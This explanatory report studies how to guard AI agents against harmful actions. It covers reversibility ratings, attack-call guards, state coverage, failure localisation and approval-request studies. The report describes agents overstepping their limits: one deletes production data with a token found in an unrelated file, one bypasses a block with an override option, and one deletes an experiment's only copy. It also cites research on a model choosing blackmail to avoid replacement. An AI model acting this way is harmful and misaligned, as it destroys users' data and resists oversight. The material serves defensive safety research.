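| Session guard, treating web visits as ordinary reads | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |

The guard would have paused 11 more attack calls than the simple rule of asking before every change, while asking only nine more times. All 11 calls were visits to web pages, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers stopped treating such visits as a possible leak (last row). The result supports watching web visits after an agent has read private data, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of attack. The 29 calls also leave out 18 successful attacks that the researchers couldn't trace to a single action.

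The test is less encouraging for the five classes themselves. One reason to grade reversibility is to let an agent make recoverable changes without asking, yet the guard asked about as often as a rule that treats every change alike. The guard averaged 1.6 requests per attack-free run and would have interrupted 651 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded. People may not read that many requests carefully. Saving a copy before each private file change, which lowers the change to R1, removed only one request from the attack-free runs.

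A pause isn't a prevented attack either. Someone would have had to refuse the call, and the agent might then have tried something else.

### Why 0.8% and 21.5% can both be right

The registry has 21.5% of its tools in R4, while Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that only 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible. The figures differ mainly because Anthropic counted each call, while Waghmare and Sufi counted each tool once, however often agents used it. A lookup that agents make a million times therefore adds a million to Anthropic's count but only one to Waghmare and Sufi's, the same as a tool for deleting databases that hardly anyone uses.

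If the two figures described the same tools, agents would have to call the average R4 tool about one thirty-fourth as often as the average other tool. That is plausible for an agent that reads dozens of files before it sends one message. But the classification methods also differ. Claude classified each call separately, using the instructions and conversation around it. The registry rates each tool by the broadest thing it can do, so a tool for changing a database is R4 even if most calls to it make small, reversible changes.

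The samples also differ. Anthropic drew its calls at random from its customers' traffic, which gives more weight to agents that make many calls, such as coding agents that edit the same files repeatedly. Some of the calls were probably tests or simulations, and for privacy reasons the researchers couldn't read the calls to check Claude's labels. Waghmare and Sufi chose their 20 servers, so their percentage doesn't describe MCP tools in general.

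The number of tools available for a kind of work can be a poor guide to how much they are used. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, found that 67% of 177,436 public MCP tools were for software development and other computing work, but these tools accounted for 90% of downloads. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, grew from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. This doesn't contradict the 0.8%, since editing a file counts as a change and is usually easy to reverse. Downloads also don't show how often an agent calls a tool after someone installs it.

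Neither percentage measures how often the shop's own agent will do something permanent. Every clean refund run has four calls, and one of them (25%), send_email, is R4.

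## Can a map cover what an agent will do?

Reversibility ratings and guards help only if someone has listed the tools to rate and thought of the facts to check. Sceptics doubt that anyone can do this well enough for an agent that chooses its own steps, because nobody has a list of its states to start from. Defenders of mapping reply that a map needs only the few facts that matter for safety.

### How quickly the states multiply

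The four yes/no facts about the $300 refund gave 2⁴ = 16 combinations, but 20 facts would give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. The shop could easily reach 20 by adding facts such as whether the customer has complained before, whether the order came in several parcels and whether the payment card has expired. With 200 refund requests a day and four calls per request, the agent would need more than three and a half years to visit every combination, even if it never repeated one.

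The shop therefore can't learn such a map from recorded runs alone. But a program can search a million states in seconds, and one rule can cover many of them. For example, a guard that permits issue_refund only when the approval is "yes" and the refund is "no" checks just those two facts, not the other 18. It permits the call in a quarter of the combinations (262,144) and blocks it in the other 786,432.

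Choosing which facts the map should record is harder, and a faster computer doesn't help. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a coding agent that wiped a production database, the live one a business relies on. The agent got the database's address from a settings file in the project it was working on. The same command would have done no damage to a local database. A map that didn't record which database the file named would show the two runs as identical. No analyst has a complete list of such facts to check a map against.

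### Why a small map might be enough

The refund guard supports the defenders' case, because only two of the 20 facts decide whether the agent may pay. Recorded behaviour also takes fewer states to describe than the arithmetic implies. The state machines that Cho and colleagues recovered from traces had only 7 to 43 states, though their choice of labels partly determined that number.

Defenders can also concede that some agents are too open-ended to map and still argue for mapping the others. The refund agent is task-specific, with six tools and one kind of request. A general-purpose coding agent often has a tool that runs any command on a computer. That one tool gives it access to every program installed there, every website the computer can reach and every password stored in a file it can read. An analyst who saw "run a command" in a list of the agent's tools would learn very little about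 what the agent might do.

This makes the dispute partly a question of degree. A task-specific agent can encounter a situation its designers didn't expect, and some parts of a general-purpose agent's work are routine. Measuring how much of a process the available records cover would help.

### What a large purchasing log covers

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, tried to measure this with a public log of a multinational company's purchases, from the first order to the final payment. The log contains 251,734 cases, 1,595,923 events and 42 distinct actions, such as recording an invoice. People and ordinary business software, not AI agents, carried out the steps. The average case had about six events, but the longest had 990.

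The researchers wanted to know how much of the recorded activity took place where the log has few examples. They call this share the state blind-spot mass:

B(τ) = the sum of N(s)/n over all states s where N(s) < τ

Here N(s) is the number of times the log contains state s, n is the total number of visits to all states, and τ is the number of examples the analyst considers sufficient. State-action blind mass applies the same idea to decisions. It is the share of decisions in which someone took an action that the log seldom shows from that state:

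Bₛₐ(τ) = the sum of N(s, a)/m over all pairs (s, a) where N(s, a) < τ

N(s, a) counts how often action a followed state s, and m is the total number of decisions. Suppose the refund agent's log contains 1,000 decisions, all from the state "checking". The agent asked for approval 900 times, closed the case 80 times and paid without approval 20 times. If the shop wants at least 50 examples, the state blind-spot mass is zero, because "checking" appears 1,000 times. The state-action blind mass is 20/1,000, or 2%, because the unapproved payment appears only 20 times.

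Pal and Bhattacharya calculated both measures with three levels of detail. These are the results when τ is 1,000:

| What each state records | States | State-action pairs | State blind-spot mass | State-action blind mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latest activity | 42 | 498 | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| Also the type of item and how the company checks the invoice | 190 | 1,217 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| Also the value, and whether a person or software acted | 668 | 3,262 | 4.6% | 12.5% |

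Adding detail to the states nearly quadrupled the state-action blind mass for the same log. The increase looks larger in the paper's abstract, which gives 1.65% and 12.5%. Both figures use the most detailed states, and the difference comes from raising τ from 50 to 1,000.

The refund agent's map would involve the same trade-off, because recording the manager's approval separates safe refunds from unsafe ones but leaves fewer examples of each.

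The choice of τ also affects which side the study seems to support. With τ at 50, more than 98% of recorded decisions have enough examples even in the most detailed version. But if a decision ended well 50 times out of 50, its true failure rate could still be about 6%. After 1,000 good results and no failures, it could still be about 0.3%. Fifty examples might be enough for choosing the wording of an email, but not for deleting a customer's account.

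Neither measure includes transitions that nobody has recorded. If the refund agent has never called delete_account, that call adds zero to the blind mass, so the shop's measured coverage could be excellent even if it has no information about its most destructive tool. Setting τ to 2 would give a rough estimate of what is missing, because the measure would then count only pairs seen once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical result, uses that share as the chance that the next decision will be a pair the log doesn't contain. The purchasing log has only 3,262 pairs in about 1.3 million decisions, so this estimate can't exceed 0.25%. That is good coverage, but the estimate assumes that the same people and software keep making the decisions, so it is of little use for predicting what an AI agent that replaces them will do.

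### The agent built from the log

Pal and Bhattacharya next tested whether they could predict an agent's performance from the log. They sorted the cases by completion time, built a simulated agent from the first 201,387 (80%) and tested it on the remaining 50,347. Splitting the cases by time makes the test fair, because a company would also use past records to judge an agent's future work.

The simulated agent contained no language model. In each state, it chose whatever action had been most common in the earlier cases. It passed the decision to a person if the state had fewer than 50 examples, if the sums of money were too large, or if the next step was too hard to predict. The researchers measured this last condition by entropy:

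H(s) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of visits to state s in which action a came next. Four equally likely actions give an entropy of 2 bits. Some changes to purchase approvals had an entropy of about 3 bits, so they were about as unpredictable as a choice between eight equally likely actions.

With a limit of 2 bits, the agent matched the recorded next step in 63.7% of the decisions it made itself, compared with the 67.5% predicted from the log. Across all the limits tested, the predictions were off by an average of 3.4 percentage points, so the earlier cases were a good guide to how well this agent would do in the later ones.

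Whole cases went less well than single decisions because a case has many steps. In the full log, 72.2% of decisions met the conditions for acting without a person, but only 49.6% of cases met them at every step. With a stricter limit of 1.5 bits, these figures fell to 53.3% and 7.1%. In the test with the 2-bit limit, the agent finished 16.1% of cases without involving a person or departing from the record. A departure isn't always a mistake, since staff might have been equally happy with a different order of steps.

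The test can't settle the dispute, because sceptics worry that an agent will do something unmapped, and this agent could choose only actions already in the log. Pal and Bhattacharya note that a real agent's state might also include its memory, documents it has read and the conversation so far. Adding these would usually spread the same records over more states, so coverage would probably be worse than in their figures.

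### Five real losses

Reports of real data losses can show how agents get past the limits of a map. In each case, the transition that destroyed the data may have been missing from the map. It may have been mapped, but with no software to block it. Or the map may have included the transition but recorded the state wrongly, such as by listing a live database as a test one.

In the earliest of the five, from July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit wiped a production database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the live system. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, mentions it among several similar losses. Someone had decided that changes were unsafe, so the map included the danger, at least in words. But the transition was unguarded because the agent could still delete the data.

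#### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. It found that a credential didn't match.
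2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It looked for an API token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single request, which deleted the production data and the backups stored with it. This took nine seconds.

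Accounts differ on the credential. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found an AWS key, a key to Amazon's cloud service. But Crane and Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, both describe a Railway token and print the command, which goes to Railway's address. Their first-hand accounts are much more likely to be right.

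When Crane wrote his account, about 30 hours after the deletion, the newest backup he could use was three months old. Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab.

Whether the transition was mapped depends on whose map we mean. PocketOS hadn't mapped it, because Crane didn't know that a token made for web domains could also delete storage. Railway knew about the deletion command and had put a 48-hour delay on it in its dashboard, but not in the interface that the agent used. An earlier article by Abdelwahab included code with one branch for immediate deletion and another for delayed deletion. He doesn't say whether the agent's request went through that code, but the code shows that Railway's engineers had considered both.

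The agent may also have relied on a false assumption. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation isn't a reliable record of why it acted, although this one fits the sequence of events.

#### A live database used as a disposable one, July 2026

Three months later, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the database behind a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reconstructs the incident from the developer's Reddit post. *Incident 1676* (AI Incident Database, 2026) dates the loss of the database to 28 July.

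The agent used Prisma, a database management tool, to compare versions of the database's structure. For this, Prisma needs a shadow database, a disposable copy for replaying earlier changes. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead, so Prisma emptied it and started rebuilding it from an outdated set of files.

All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because they weren't in the outdated files. The developer could restore or rebuild most of the content from backups and other sources.

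This is a clear case of a false assumption about the state. Emptying a shadow database is normal, and the action was wrong only because this database wasn't disposable. A guard that relied on the agent's command to identify the shadow database would have allowed the action. To block it, the guard would have needed an independent list of live databases.

Prisma's documentation also warned users not to give the same address for both databases, but the tool emptied the shadow database without asking for confirmation, as Madden, who writes for the company, explains. Only 11 days before the loss, Prisma (2026) had extended its safety check for AI agents to another command that can destroy data. The command that caused the loss sounds like a harmless comparison, so a list of obviously dangerous commands could easily have left it out.

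#### Folders that led to live files, September 2026

In September, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock-options data. The agent was supposed to copy the files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. It completed ten of 11 jobs without trouble, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). For the last one, it had to rebuild a test environment that contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point elsewhere on the computer, in this case to the live files.

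*Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* reports that the agent cleaned up the test environment with a script it had written itself. The script treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which roughly 7,300 were meant to be deleted and 48,218 were live. This took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The damage included the project's Git repository, which the developer would normally have used to recover earlier versions. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the repository's file history was unrecoverable.

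The developer had correctly identified the main hazard, damage to the originals, and had told the agent to avoid it. The false assumption was that everything inside the test folder belonged to the test. A guard limiting deletions to that folder would also have failed if it had checked only the folder's name. It would have had to follow each junction to find where the files really were.

Claude Opus 5 made a similar mistake when it took a developer's home directory for a temporary backup, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*.

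#### A finished television season, October 2026

The Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, an athletic competition show, lost its finished edit weeks before release. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted the edit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The raw footage survived, but the editors have to cut the season again.

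No report explains what the agent was supposed to be doing, so we can't tell whether anyone had mapped the deletion. TV4, which commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead of AI. The programme director blamed a failed backup system. If staff believed the backup worked, they were wrong about the system's state and would have rated the deletion as reversible when it wasn't.

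### What the maps would have needed

The missing fact is easy to find after a loss, so the table below shows only which approach would have prompted someone to look for it beforehand. An analyst using that approach might still have missed it.

| Loss | Fact the map needed | Approach most likely to prompt the question |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Whether a code freeze is in force | A state machine with the freeze as a guard on every change |
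| PocketOS | What each token within the agent's reach can do | Action-consequence mapping, if it covers credentials as well as tools |
| Shadow database | Whether the address belongs to a live database | Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of the command's inputs |
| Junctions | Where each folder really leads | A data-flow diagram that includes the live files |
| Television edit | Whether someone has tested the backup | A reversibility rating, which requires a usable copy |

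System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) might have helped with several of these, because analysts using it examine where a controller gets its information and how that information could be wrong.

Recovering a map from past runs would probably have helped least in the September case. The ten earlier jobs had gone well, so their traces wouldn't have included the deletion. Even if every job had a 20% chance of disaster, ten in a row would go well about one time in nine. The last job also involved rebuilding the test environment, which the earlier ones didn't, so their success was weak evidence about its risk.

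A diagram of the agent's intended steps would also have missed some routes that begin with an error. The PocketOS agent started looking for a token after it found a mismatch. Madden describes another route, in which a database tool blocks a dangerous command and its error message names the option that overrides the block. An agent trying to finish its task may add that option. In one case he cites, a request to change one field ended with the loss of 87 tables.

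### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

Like the failures reported on GitHub, these incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many runs ended safely. People are also more likely to publish a dramatic failure than a small or embarrassing one. All five losses were deletions, but that doesn't mean agents rarely make mistaken payments, because a shop that refunds the wrong customer may never notice or may choose not to report it.

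Claude models were involved in at least three of the five cases. We can't conclude from this that Claude is more likely to delete data than its competitors, because we don't know how much people use each model for similar work.

The evidence for individual cases is also uneven. The AI Incident Database's entry on the July loss relies on the developer's own post and two blogs, one of which dates the loss to early August. The September account comes from a Reddit post that no longer exists. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells security software and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

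### Mapping what a general agent can reach

At least four of the five losses involved coding agents, which fits the defenders' view that general-purpose agents are harder to map. This pattern doesn't prove that task-specific agents are safer, because developers use coding agents heavily and often discuss their accidents online. The cases also suggest that a developer who can't list a general-purpose agent's steps can still map it by listing the accounts, files and databases it can reach and what it could do to each.

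The PocketOS incident shows how much this could matter. Crane complained that all of Railway's tokens had complete access. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed, including tokens for a single project or environment, but conceded that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. If the only token on the computer had been limited to staging, the request to delete production data would have failed, whatever steps led to it. PocketOS wouldn't have had to predict that the agent would respond to a mismatched credential by deleting storage.

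A fixed set of tools can limit an agent in the same way, but a predefined tool can still delete the wrong thing, and the limit applies only to calls that go through the server providing the tools. Abdelwahab therefore overstates the protection when recommending that agents connect through Railway's Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, where the tools are predefined, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". If the agent can also run commands and finds a token in a file, it can contact Railway directly, as the PocketOS agent did.

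Madden acknowledges the same limit for database software. The latest version of Prisma has no shadow database and no command for resetting everything, so an agent can't repeat the July mistake with it. But an agent with the database password can bypass Prisma and send commands directly to the database. Prisma plans a service that makes changes for the agent in databases Prisma hosts, so the agent never needs the password. The agent could still request a harmful change, but the developer would have only one route to guard.

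## Is the dangerous step the harmful act or an earlier decision?

By its own account, the PocketOS agent guessed that a deletion would affect only the test system, then sent the command that wiped the live database. Engineers disagree about which step a map should mark. Those who rate actions mark the one that does the damage. Others say the agent went wrong earlier, when it adopted a false belief, and that the map should mark that step.

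### The case for marking the act

Software can check a harmful call before it runs, but an agent's earlier false belief may never be written down where software could check it. *CASEL* (2026) describes a controller that scores each call before it runs, multiplying the chance that the call is wrong by how bad the consequences would be. The controller can then run the call, check it, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system), ask the user a question, ask for approval or refuse.

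To estimate the chance that a refund is wrong, the controller has to assess whether the agent's belief about which order to refund is correct. The score therefore depends on the same belief that the other side wants to check earlier.

### The case for looking earlier

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, calls issue_refund and writes a polite confirmation. Shah considers it a "category error" to blame the issue_refund call, because the agent had made the decision one step earlier.

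Shah's software tests this by going back to a step, letting the agent choose again many times and counting how often the run still ends badly. If the agent nearly always pays again when it chooses again at issue_refund, the decision came earlier. A new choice at one step also changes everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore picks the last step at which choosing again still makes a measurable difference. The method found the right step in a synthetic test with a planted answer, but Shah hasn't validated it on real failures.

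*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs of agents that wrote software, operated computers and analysed scientific data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. After that mistake, the agent failed to complete its task 69.5% of the time. In software engineering, 3% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one.

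These figures are consistent with one early error causing the rest, but they don't prove it, since a hard task could cause both the first mistake and the later ones. About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point.

### Prefix values

Instead of asking someone to read a failed run and judge where it went wrong, researchers can resume the agent from each step and see how often it still succeeds. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, do this for coding agents. They call the chance of success from a given step its prefix value:

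V(hₜ) = P(success | the agent resumes from hₜ with its remaining steps)

Here hₜ is everything the agent has done and seen up to step t. A Markov estimate of future harm uses only the current state, but this agent receives its whole conversation as input. Plotting the values for every step gives a V-curve.

The value drop at step t is the chance of success that the agent lost there, and the responsibility share is that drop as a fraction of the starting value:

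Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

ρₜ = Δₜ / V(h₀)

A failed run ends with a value of zero, so the shares of its steps add up to 100%. A step that improves the agent's chances has a negative share.

Shen and colleagues define three more terms:

- **Decisive step:** the step with the largest drop.
- **Point of no return:** the first step after which the value stays so low that the researchers can be 95% confident it is below 0.15.
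- **Cliff or erosion:** a failure is a cliff if one step accounts for at least half of the loss, and erosion if the loss is more spread out. The researchers first smooth the curve so that it never rises.

Suppose a customer of the online shop has placed two orders and the second arrived damaged. The refund agent starts with an even chance of refunding the right one. These values are invented:

| Step | What the agent does | Value afterwards | Drop | Share of the loss |
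|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.50 | | |
| 1 | Reads the first order | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | Reads the second order | 0.44 | 0.06 | 12% |
| 3 | Decides that the first order was the damaged one and reads it again | 0.13 | 0.31 | 62% |
| 4 | Asks the manager to approve a refund for the first order | 0.06 | 0.07 | 14% |
| 5 | Refunds the first order | 0 | 0.06 | 12% |

This is a cliff, and the decisive step is the third, whose only tool call is a harmless lookup. Someone who rates actions would mark the fifth step because it is the only one that moves money, but it accounts for only 12% of the loss. A guard at the fifth step could stop the wrong payment, but the customer would keep waiting for the right one. If someone corrected the agent at the third step, it could still complete the task.

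The step that researchers identify as the point of no return depends on how many times they resume the agent. If 2 of 32 continuations after step 4 succeeded, the estimated success rate would be 0.06, but the true rate could still be about 0.17, so they would place the point of no return at step 5. If none of 24 continuations succeeded, the upper limit would be 0.10, which is low enough to place it at step 4.

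### How to resume a failed run

Shen and colleagues used 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests that check each repair. Their first agent used the model Qwen3.6-27B and could take up to 100 steps. They ran it eight times on each task.

To rebuild a state, they started a fresh copy of the task's environment and repeated the agent's recorded commands in order. After each command, they checked that the output and changed files matched the original run, and dropped the run if anything important differed. They then gave the agent its original conversation up to that step and let it continue with new random choices, within what remained of its 100 steps.

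They ran eight continuations from every fifth step up to step 50 and from every tenth step after that. Where the value fell by at least 0.25 between two of these points, they tested steps between them to locate the drop more precisely. They ran up to 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop. Each curve took 331 continuations on average, for a total of 15,576 across the study's 47 failed runs.

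### Where the first agent lost its tasks

The decisive step came early, a median of 28% of the way through the run, and the point of no return followed a median of six steps later. In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came at or before the agent's first edit to the code.

One task was to fix a spacing bug in Matplotlib, a program for drawing charts. Nine of the 32 continuations after step 5 succeeded. At step 6, the agent decided that the fault must be in a different part of the code and searched for the file. None of the 32 continuations after that step succeeded, although the search changed nothing.

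Reads like this one made up 81% of decisive steps but also 75% of all steps, so reading isn't especially risky. The loss seems to come from what the agent concludes. This supports looking for an earlier decision, because step 6 would have been rated harmless based on its tool call.

However, only 17 of the 47 failures were cliffs, in which a single decision explained most of the failure. The other 30 were erosion, in which the agent lost its chance of success over many steps.

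The decisive step is also hard to locate. Only 13 runs had 32 continuations on both sides of it. When the researchers simulated the whole procedure on curves with a known answer, it found the exact step 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time.

### Can a judge find the first mistake?

Reading a run takes much less computation than resuming it hundreds of times, so developers often ask a language model to find the first mistake. In 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested this approach on systems of several agents working together in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* The best methods identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the exact step only 14.2% of the time.

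Newer models still have difficulty identifying the exact step. Rahman and colleagues tested six, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, against their human labels. The models identified that step correctly in 7% to 32% of the long software and computer-use runs, and in 37% to 63% of the shorter scientific runs.

Judges have similar trouble when the mistake is dangerous. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains runs in which an agent took a risky step without any attacker, such as transferring money before confirming the recipient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 for telling unsafe runs from safe ones, but only 36 for finding the risky steps and naming the type of mistake, even though a guess within three steps counted as correct. A judge may therefore be more useful for choosing which runs a person should read than for deciding where to put a guard.

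These studies assume that the human labels are right. Shen and colleagues compared labels with the measured curves instead. Four OpenAI models read the 47 failed runs and gave 162 labels, along with 26 answers of "no mistake":

| Where the label fell | Labels |
|---|---|
| Before the decisive step | 67 |
| On the decisive step | 7 |
| After it, but no later than the point of no return | 45 |
| After the point of no return | 43 |

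In the Matplotlib run, three judges marked step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full. The fourth marked step 49, a test that passed.

Errors in the measured steps can't fully explain why the four models matched them only 4% of the time. Based on the simulation's figures, a judge that always picked the true decisive step would match the measured one about 28% of the time.

The researchers also measured the value just before and just after 95 of the labelled steps, and found no drop at 64 of them. They may have missed some drops, because they used as few as 16 continuations on each side. With that few, a real fall from 0.50 to 0.40 would show up as no drop about a third of the time.

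A human annotator with a software-engineering background did little better. The annotator labelled 30 of the failed runs without seeing the curves, and of the 23 steps marked, two were decisive and ten came after the point of no return. But the annotator marked a mistake in only one of ten successful runs, while the two newest models each marked one in eight. Because the study used a single annotator, it can't show how much people would differ. Rahman and colleagues' annotators agreed fairly well on the first mistake, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

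Part of the mismatch comes from the judges' instructions. Shen and colleagues gave the judges Rahman and colleagues' definition of a mistake, which includes thoughts and actions that commit the agent to something but not passive reads. The judges could have marked the mistaken thought behind a read, but the definition steered them towards visible changes. Edits made up 31% of the judges' labels but only 6% of the decisive steps.

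The definition also requires the step to be wrong given what the agent knew at the time. An agent might sensibly open one of two files and find something misleading there, which would lower its chance of success even though it had made no mistake. A first-mistake label and a drop in the V-curve can therefore mark different steps without either being wrong.

### Does restarting at the right step help?

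If the curves show where an agent loses a task, restarting it there should help. Shen and colleagues define the restart point as the first step where a fresh attempt, limited to the number of steps left, is at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. They calculated that restarting there would raise success on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, while restarting wherever a model judge flagged a mistake would lower it to between 36% and 41%.

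The comparison favours the measured restart point because the calculation assumes that restarting there never interrupts a run that would have succeeded. It makes no such assumption for the judges, and the newest ones would restart most successful runs. Among failed runs alone, restarting at GPT-6.1 Sol's label would succeed 32% of the time, slightly more than the 29% for the measured restart point. Restarting every failed run at step 10 would succeed more often than either, at 37%. The measured restart point's advantage over this judge therefore comes entirely from not interrupting successful runs.

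The researchers then actually restarted the agent eight times for each of the 30 runs that had a restart point. These attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with a predicted 45% for restarting and an estimated 26% for continuing without restarting.

In 13 of the 30 runs, the restart point was the beginning, where restarting and continuing are the same, so any difference between the two estimates is chance. The result is stronger without those runs: fresh attempts succeeded 49% of the time, and continuations succeeded 25% of the time. This is good evidence that some failing runs are worth abandoning early. But finding a restart point this way takes hundreds of continuations, so the method is suited to studying failures, not monitoring an agent at work.

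Restarting also discards any good work the agent has done. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that changes one step of a failed run and reruns the steps after it. The method repaired a substantial share of failures in mathematics, programming and two kinds of web research.

### A second, weaker agent

Shen and colleagues repeated the study with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, which succeeded in 34% of its attempts, compared with 68% for the first agent. They used 20,720 continuations to build curves for 60 failed runs. The decisive step came at a median of 27% of the way through the run, and 40 of the 60 failures were erosion. Of the judges' 217 labels, 14 fell on the decisive step. Resuming from the restart point raised expected success by only five percentage points.

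These curves are harder to interpret because 58% of the continuations ran out of steps. A falling value might mean that the agent had adopted a wrong idea, or only that it had too few steps left to finish. When ten of the runs got a full 100 steps after each restart, the decisive step moved later in all ten.

### A lost task is not a lasting harm

The curves describe a narrow set of tasks. Only 21 of the 150 were informative for the first agent, because it solved most of the others almost every time or almost never. A task the agent never solves has no decisive step, since there is no chance of success to lose.

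The researchers also had to drop 17 of the 64 failed runs they selected, mostly because a command printed something different the second time, such as a random code. A shop would have more trouble because it can't ask a real customer to repeat a conversation 300 times. It would need simulated customers and payments.

The bigger problem is that the point of no return depends on whether the agent can still complete its task, not on whether it has caused harm. When a coding agent settles on a wrong diagnosis in a test environment, its chance of success may fall to zero, but no harm is done because the developer can delete the environment and start again.

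An agent can also do permanent harm while succeeding at its task. In one run described by Rahman and colleagues, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project, so it deleted the largest folder it found, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent then finished the project and passed its tests. Freeing the space probably raised its chance of success, so a V-curve would have shown the deletion as progress. The researchers found 65 unsafe actions in their collection, 75% of them irreversible, including some in runs that passed.

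### What an experiment on harm would measure

To settle the dispute for harmful actions, researchers would need a second curve:

H(hₜ) = P(the run causes the harm | the agent resumes from hₜ)

A test of the refund agent could use a sandbox with copies of the shop's records and a simulated payment company, starting from runs in which the agent had refunded the wrong order. H would reach 1 when the money moved. A jump from 0.10 to 0.80 when the agent settled on the wrong order would support looking for the earlier decision. If H stayed near 0.10 until the payment, there would be no earlier decision to find, and the shop would have to guard the refund itself.

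Lasting harm could still be preventable after the act, since the shop can stop a pending payment or restore a recently deleted account. The sandbox would therefore have to include these repairs and record how long each remained possible.

The researchers could also compare correcting the agent's belief with blocking the call, starting both from the same saved step. For each remedy, they would count completed tasks and harmful outcomes, including cases where a blocked agent caused the same harm another way. They would need to test both remedies on runs that had ended well, since a correction that fixes bad runs might also disrupt good ones.

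*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a method that takes each possible action at a saved point, resumes the agent after it, and records success, cost and critical errors separately.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) looked for the decision inside a model's written reasoning. They used a fictional scenario in which the model can blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and resumed the reasoning 100 times from each sentence. Sentences that planned the blackmail strongly affected whether it happened, while sentences about the model's own survival had almost no effect. The planning sentences were also hard to remove, because the model often wrote the same idea later. A single correction to the refund agent might fail for the same reason.

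*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) found, in a similar set of dilemmas, that a one-word choice between harm and refusal almost perfectly predicted the tool call the model then made. This fits the view that the decision comes before the act, but the result comes from only one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) comes closest to the full experiment. The researchers rebuilt real incidents in sandboxes, returned to the moment just before the first harmful action in each of 208 runs, and had the model make that choice five more times. They then changed one element of the situation at a time to see which changes reduced the harm. They didn't repeat any earlier choices, so the test doesn't show when the harm became likely.

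The researchers found that in 64 of 164 harmful runs, the agent had already read something that revealed the danger, such as a list of empty placeholder files, but went ahead without recognising the hazard. They therefore recommend repeating the warning when the agent is about to act, for instance by attaching it to a tool's output.

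## Does stopping the agent at marked points work?

A warning attached to a tool's output helps only if whoever decides on the next call pays attention to it. Once a shop has marked issue_refund as dangerous, it can ask a person about each call, let software decide, or refuse every call. A manager may know things that no record contains, such as what the customer said on the phone, but may also stop reading the requests after fifty of them. Software checks every request the same way, but it can use only the facts and rules it receives. Refusing every call requires nobody's attention, but it also blocks refunds that customers should get.

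### How carefully people read approval requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its users before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic began handing most of these decisions to a second model by default, and gave its reasons in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users had approved 97% of the requests. Most commands are harmless, and if 97% of them were safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

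To find out whether people notice a dangerous command, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

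| | Checker blocked the command | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

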